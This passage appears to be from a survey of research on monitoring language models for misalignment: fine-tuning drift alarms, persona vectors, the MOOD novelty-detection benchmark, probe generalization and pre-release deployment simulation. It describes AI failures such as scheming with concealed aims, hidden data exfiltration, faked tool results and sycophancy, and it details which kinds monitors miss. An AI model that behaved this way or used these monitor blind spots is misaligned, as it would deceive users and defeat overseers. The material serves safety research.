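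Longer training makes false alarms more common. During 626 steps of training on ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on position along the axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints, none of which were dangerous. A developer who watched only for large drift would therefore often stop harmless runs. Including the number of training steps in the alarm and adding a long harmless run to its calibration data largely solved this.

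### How much the monitor depends on earlier failures

Both harmful test datasets consisted of bad advice, as did one of the calibration datasets. The researchers therefore refitted the monitor on the other datasets and the reckless sports stories, with no advice data. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs, so it does not need examples from the same subject.

When they also removed the sports stories, it missed 68.0% of the dangerous checkpoints. Mistral's monitor still missed only 1.9%, because 65 of its remaining calibration checkpoints were dangerous. The other three models had 3, 0 and 0 dangerous calibration checkpoints, and their monitors missed every dangerous checkpoint in the test.

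This result was inevitable for the two models with no calibration checkpoint above 6% misalignment. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a misalignment rate higher than any it was trained on. The monitor could therefore never raise an alarm for these models, however far their activations drifted. Another method might detect unusual drift without examples of failure, but it would also have to distinguish it from the drift caused by harmless training.

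### Recalibration for new settings

The monitor can also fail when the training method or the model changes. Most training in the study used LoRA, whereas full fine-tuning changes all the weights. The table gives results for the random forest.

| Change | Missed with the original calibration | Missed after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 21.7% | 8.9% |
| Reworded trait instructions | 8.8% | 4.6% |
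| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 100% | 16.4% |

For the first two rows, the researchers changed only the alarm threshold. The signal still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.931 under full fine-tuning and 0.984 with reworded instructions, but the old threshold was too high. Finding the better threshold for full fine-tuning required labels from the new runs. For each of the two larger models, the researchers first used a monitor calibrated on the four smaller models, then fitted a new monitor to the larger model's own calibration runs. A developer could not have predicted from the unlabelled readings that the original monitor would work on Phi-4 and fail on Qwen.

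The hardest case was a model that was already misaligned when fine-tuning began. The original monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint. After recalibration, at thresholds from 5% to 15%, it caught them all but also flagged every safe one. Higher thresholds gave fewer false alarms but missed more dangerous checkpoints. The monitor measures change from the starting point, so it is poorly suited to a model that starts out unsafe.

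### Gradients and adapter weights

A signal that takes less compute would come from quantities that training already produces. One is the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights. Another is rotation of the adapter, the small set of weights that LoRA adds. If *v*ₜ is the vector of adapter weights at step *t*, researchers can compute the cosine of the angle between *v*ₜ₋₅ − *v*ₜ and *v*ₜ₊₅ − *v*ₜ. The cosine is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line, 0 if they turn at a right angle and 1 if they reverse.

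Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp transition in such measurements as a model became misaligned, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this transition recurs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also tried the opposite order.

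The adapter rotated sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but this did not coincide with the changes in misaligned answers. The later phases had no distinct turn, although the model's behaviour changed in them too. The rotation measure rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Gradient norms were generally lower in the safe phase, but no clear spike marked the onset of misalignment.

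The behavioural results were also misleading at first because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and further training on risky advice did not make it misaligned again, which a developer might easily have mistaken for lasting protection. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

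This evidence comes from one model and mainly one dataset, although Rao and colleagues saw similar trends with bad medical advice. They did not measure drift along trait directions, so their results do not contradict those of Nghiem and colleagues, who also found that training loss and the overall size of the weight change were poor signals. The results from Rao and colleagues suggest two further tests for the trait monitor. The first is to try it on repeated fine-tuning, in which later phases may begin with a misaligned model. The second is to match the lengths of harmful and safe answers, since the experiment with sports stories matched the prompts but the answers may still have differed in length.

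### Forecasts from the training data

Identifying harmful data before training on it would be better still. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) proposed doing this with directions much like those of the trait monitor. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain description of a trait and produces two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that does not. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Before any fine-tuning, a developer can measure how far a dataset shifts activations along this vector.

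Some evidence suggests that the character shown in fine-tuning data affects misalignment more than the data's factual errors do. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on answers written in an "evil" character, and both became much more misaligned than when fine-tuned on incorrect advice. Persona vectors also seem durable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that they form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model.

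This method needs a description of the trait but no record of earlier failures. It is harder to use as an alarm. When Nghiem and colleagues monitored fine-tuning by measuring drift along an "evil" vector, they missed only 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints but got 25.5% false alarms, even with a regressor fitted to labelled runs.

OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find related features, including "misaligned persona" features that become more active in misaligned models, and proposed using such features as an early warning. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, an "assistant persona" feature fell most in activity compared with control models. That comparison required models already known to be misaligned.

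A more direct approach is to imitate the effect of fine-tuning on the data. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) averages a dataset's representations and adds the result to the activations of the model before fine-tuning, to see how it behaves. Someone still has to decide which behaviours to test and which of them are harmful.

Activations from before fine-tuning may also help predict which questions a model will answer harmfully afterward. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* used a model's original activations on each test question to predict how harmful its answers would be after fine-tuning. These activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmfulness between questions, but fitting the prediction required harmfulness scores from models that had already been fine-tuned.

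The largest test of such forecasts does not use activations at all. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure with multiple-choice questions. Their forecaster combines four numbers:

- how often this kind of failure followed fine-tuning in earlier runs;
- how consistently the data encourages it, as judged by a language model that inspects the data;
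- how broadly the data encourages bad behaviour in general, judged in the same way;
- how often the model already chose the bad answer before fine-tuning.

The forecaster was fitted to outcomes from 12 weaker models and tested on five stronger ones with new datasets. It reached an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for leading language models that made forecasts from a sample of the data. When one of those models also received the same four numbers as the forecaster, its AUROC rose to 0.785, but its probabilities were much less accurate than the forecaster's. The labelled runs therefore still helped in deciding how seriously to take a warning, and one of the four numbers came from them.

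Removing the training examples flagged using the forecaster often reduced misaligned choices on the multiple-choice questions. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

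## Novelty detectors tested on unforeseen safety failures

The monitor for fine-tuning needed earlier runs that had gone wrong, so it could easily miss kinds of failure nobody has recorded. Feng and colleagues tested a more general alarm that flags conversations unlike the training data. Their benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), measures how well such alarms catch safety failures that a monitor's developers did not foresee. Adding these alarms to an ordinary safety classifier caught more failures, though almost none of certain kinds. It also flagged conversations that were merely unusual.

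### Keeping the failures out of training

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to read a conversation and output the probability that it is unsafe. Developers run one alongside an assistant to block or report bad responses. Published guard models are hard to test on unforeseen failures because their developers trained them on large collections of safety data. If a guard model catches a failure, an outsider cannot tell whether it generalized or was trained on similar examples. Developers would also soon add any newly discovered failure to the next guard model's training data, so the test would go out of date.

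Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on data that deliberately left out certain known failures. The data consisted of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. One language model wrote the responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful they actually were. The seven kinds of failure they held back for testing were:

- jailbreaks, in which a specially written prompt gets the assistant to help with something harmful;
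- deception about missing tools, in which the assistant pretends to have a tool it lacks or reports a failed operation as a success;
- hidden tool use, in which the assistant does something nobody asked for, such as sending out a user's data, and does not mention it;
- insecure code, taken from the dataset that first produced emergent misalignment;
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful aim and a plan to conceal it;
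- extreme sycophancy, in which the assistant flatters the user lavishly;
- controlling responses, which subtly push users towards actions that harm them.

The first four have prompts unlike those in training. The last three pair ordinary prompts with unusual responses.

To check whether the failures had leaked into the training data, Feng and colleagues had a language model search it for each failure's defining property. The model flagged at most 7.8% of training conversations for any failure, usually far fewer, and most of those were false positives. The guard models' pretraining data probably included similar behaviour, but the researchers argue that models mainly learn what counts as unsafe in later training.

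Such checks matter because even a small flaw in a test set can reverse a result. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a novelty detection benchmark whose "unfamiliar" examples included a class from the training data. Correcting the test raised AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than guessing, to 0.911.

### Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the *i*th of *n* tokens a probability of *pᵢ*, then

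perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*].

If a model assigns every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict the safe training conversations, so a high perplexity suggests that a conversation differs from them.

Mahalanobis distance uses activations instead. The researchers recorded a guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of each safe training conversation, then computed their mean *μ* and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The distance of a new conversation with activations *h* is

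√[(*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)].

In an invented two-dimensional example, the safe conversations are centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides each by its standard deviation before computing the distance.

| Conversation | Activations | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
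| A | (6, 0) | 6 | 1.5 |
| B | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| C | (4, 2) | 4.5 | 2.2 |

B is the most novel, even though it is closest to the centre, because safe conversations rarely vary that much along the second axis. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that the measure assumes the familiar data forms a roughly elliptical cloud and depends on a good estimate of the covariance.

The researchers added the novelty score to the guard model's score:

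combined score = guard score + λ · novelty score.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the alarm threshold is 5. A conversation with a guard score of −2 and a Mahalanobis distance of 60 scores 4 and passes. If its distance were 90, it would score 7 and trigger the alarm, even with the same guard score. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. Choosing λ this way requires labels on ID data but none on the new failures.

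### Which failures the monitors caught

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B. Each monitor's threshold allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. "Both" averages the two novelty scores after putting them on a common scale.

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | Five guard models | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
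| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
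| Average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Average recall rose from 38.8% for the guard model alone to 45.7% with both novelty scores. These published averages include the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, which every monitor in the table caught about 90% of the time. For the seven unforeseen kinds alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

The improvement came mostly from jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy. Every method the researchers tried on this model caught less than 2% of the insecure code and less than 3% of the deception about missing tools. A developer who looked only at the average might not realize that the monitor missed nearly all of these failures.

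Perplexity may miss deception about tools because it averages over the whole conversation. Suppose a conversation has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. If one token's probability drops to 0.01, the perplexity rises only from 2 to 2.08. If 30 tokens instead drop to 0.1 each, it rises to 3.24. Flattery affects many tokens in a response, while a false report about a tool may involve only a few unusual ones.

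The ensemble of five guard models used the highest of its members' scores, so one high score was enough to trigger the alarm. It did slightly worse than a single guard model because its members' outputs were highly correlated, a problem that also limits panels of language models. An ensemble built on Qwen2.5 7B had slightly higher average recall than a single model, 33.5% against 32.0%.

The researchers also asked an instruction-tuned model to rate how well each conversation followed a set of written principles. This method caught 14.7% of hidden tool use, more than any monitor in the table, but its average recall was only 18.2%. It gave some harmless conversations very poor ratings, so the threshold for flagging a conversation had to be strict.

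### Unfamiliar and unsafe conversations

Feng and colleagues tested how the monitors handle harmless novelty by machine-translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false positive rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance, which correctly detected that the conversations were unfamiliar, raised it to 98.4%.

At that rate, one small group of new users could nearly double the number of conversations to review. If a service had a million harmless conversations and 1% were in a language the detector had not seen, that 1% would produce about 9,800 false alarms and the rest about 9,900.

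*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) also points out that researchers usually test whether a novelty detector separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, without considering whether the monitored model handles those inputs correctly. A detector could get a perfect score on that test and still predict failures poorly.

False alarms of this kind can be easy to fix. When the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector, its false positive rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. Someone first has to confirm that the conversations are harmless, but 20 is not many to check. The fix may also make the detector miss harmful Swahili conversations, since they would presumably get lower novelty scores too. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so it does not test for this.

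### Failures that look familiar inside the model

The monitor that flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations flagged only 1.8% of the insecure code. The model's activations were apparently much more unusual for Swahili than for insecure code, a kind of unsafe response that the guard model had never seen.

Feng and colleagues suggest that representations can lose distinctions that did not matter in training. For example, every tool call in their training data succeeded, so a guard model could fit the data perfectly without representing whether a call had returned an error. A conversation about a failed call might then produce much the same activations as one about a successful call, and no distance computed from those activations would distinguish the two. The CoinRun agent may have had a similar limitation, since its activations did not seem to represent the coin.

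The researchers plotted the activations of a guard model built on Qwen2.5 32B along their two main directions. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, as did sycophantic and controlling ones. Insecure code and deception about tools lay further away. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised recall on these two categories most in relative terms, but the absolute gains were small. Recall rose from zero to 3.2% on insecure code, compared with a rise from 32.0% to 54.2% on jailbreaks. Examples far from the line on a two-dimensional plot can therefore still go undetected.

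The evidence of collapse is clearer in image classifiers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance would identify dogs as unfamiliar. It did barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.537. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its representations of the two overlapped.

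They found a second problem, which arises even when the network represents the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. Only a few directions may separate the two, and variation along all the others obscures the difference. Restricting the distance to the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, which a developer preparing for unforeseen failures doesn't have. Directions that helped with one set of images also made detection worse on others.

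In MOOD, distances from the pretrained Gemma model gave lower average recall (39.4%) than distances from the guard model (44.8%), although the pretrained model might retain distinctions that guard training discards. Guard training probably makes some safety-related differences more prominent while suppressing others.

More capable pretrained models may preserve more of the relevant distinctions. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested novelty detectors on 59 combinations of model and task. Mahalanobis distance, computed without class labels, generally worked better with larger and newer models. However, the language tests used requests of an unfamiliar type or text from a different source. A harmful response to an ordinary question might differ much less from the familiar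 data.

### Larger models and more varied training data

Feng and colleagues repeated their tests with six models from two families. The table gives average recall, which again includes the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation.

| Base model | Guard model alone | Guard + both novelty scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.5% |
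| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 40.8% |

In the Qwen family, adding novelty scores to the smallest guard model helped about as much as using a guard model 20 times larger. Recall also rose steadily with size. In the Gemma family, novelty scores added almost nothing at 27 billion parameters. The researchers used the same training settings for every size, which they suspect did not suit the largest Gemma model. In the hardest cases, no method on any of the six models, large or small, caught more than 6% of the deception about missing tools or 4% of the insecure code.

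Developers could also train guard models on more kinds of failure, hoping the models will generalize to the rest. To test this, the researchers added the held-back failures to the training data of the Gemma 2 9B guard model. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because some of the seven kinds resemble each other. For instance, adding examples of hidden tool use raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

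They therefore compared two ways of training on the other six kinds of failure. In the first, they trained six guard models, each with one extra kind, and counted a conversation as caught if any model flagged it. In the second, they trained a single guard model on all six kinds. If variety itself helps, the single model should do better.

| Failure left out | Original guard model | Any of six guard models | One guard model trained on all six |
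|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Training on a variety of failures clearly helped detect hidden tool use and scheming, but elsewhere it made little difference or did slightly worse. The comparison somewhat favours the six separate models, because each can falsely flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%. Even so, training on six other kinds of failure missed almost all insecure code.

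### Classifiers tested on left-out datasets

MOOD holds back whole kinds of failure, which makes it stricter than the usual test, where the training and test examples come from the same datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much difference this makes for probes that detect malicious prompts. The study trained probes on the activations of four language models, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. The leave-one-dataset-out test trained a probe on 17 of the datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset.

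With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on left-out datasets. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Results on individual datasets varied far more. A probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in one left-out dataset, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none of them. The Llama probe caught only 42.8% of the requests in another dataset, all of which were harmful.

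One likely reason is that a probe can learn to recognize the dataset. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so anything that identifies the source, such as email formatting, also predicts the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. But the drop also occurred on datasets that mix both kinds of prompt, and removing the 14 features that Fomin identified as shortcuts hardly changed the result.

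Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, changed overall accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. One of them, removing the directions that best identify a prompt's source, raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another, which suggests that some of those directions also carry information about harm. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance was 5.8 points less accurate than the ordinary probe.

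Other work also finds that success on new data depends on the shift. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.63 on another. Describing each activation relative to a set of reference examples raised this to 0.753, but did not help probes that detect unsafe content on average. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports better results under mild shifts. A probe trained once predicted errors better than the model's own confidence in all six models tested when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering information. When they made two of these changes at once, the probe was still better in five of the six.

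One safeguard is to include examples that would expose a suspected shortcut. For their sycophancy probe, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, added honest answers that agree with a user who is right. A probe that had only learned to detect agreement would mislabel these as sycophantic. This safeguard works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of, so tests on left-out datasets remain useful.

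### Using novelty detectors before release

The MOOD detectors need a conversation as input, including the assistant's response, so at best they can stop a bad response before the user sees it. If the assistant has already used a tool to send out private data, the detectors flag the conversation too late to prevent the leak.

To get a warning before release, a developer would need realistic conversations with a model that nobody is using yet. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI produces them. The researchers take users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. They then use other language models to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common the known kinds will be, which in effect labels the responses. A developer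 could instead fit a novelty detector to the new model's safety training data, run it on the unlabelled responses and review those it flags, but Williams and colleagues did not test this.

The results suggest that replaying conversations can reveal unforeseen failures. GPT-5.1 repeatedly used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. An automated audit of replayed conversations would have found this before release. The frequency of this behavior was harder to estimate. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses compared with an actual rate of 35.2, mainly because the replay did not match the real system closely enough.

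Tool use is particularly difficult to test because a coding assistant may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services as they were at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI's researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only services. When a model was then shown a real and a simulated continuation, it did no better than chance at picking the real one. Outside researchers rarely have the records this requires. They can replay public chat logs instead, but forecasts based on those were less accurate.

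Even a replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble and correcting the estimates afterwards. That would not reveal failures that depend on abilities or tools the earlier model lacked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built for long tasks that failed during use by employees, in ways the company's tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and monitoring.
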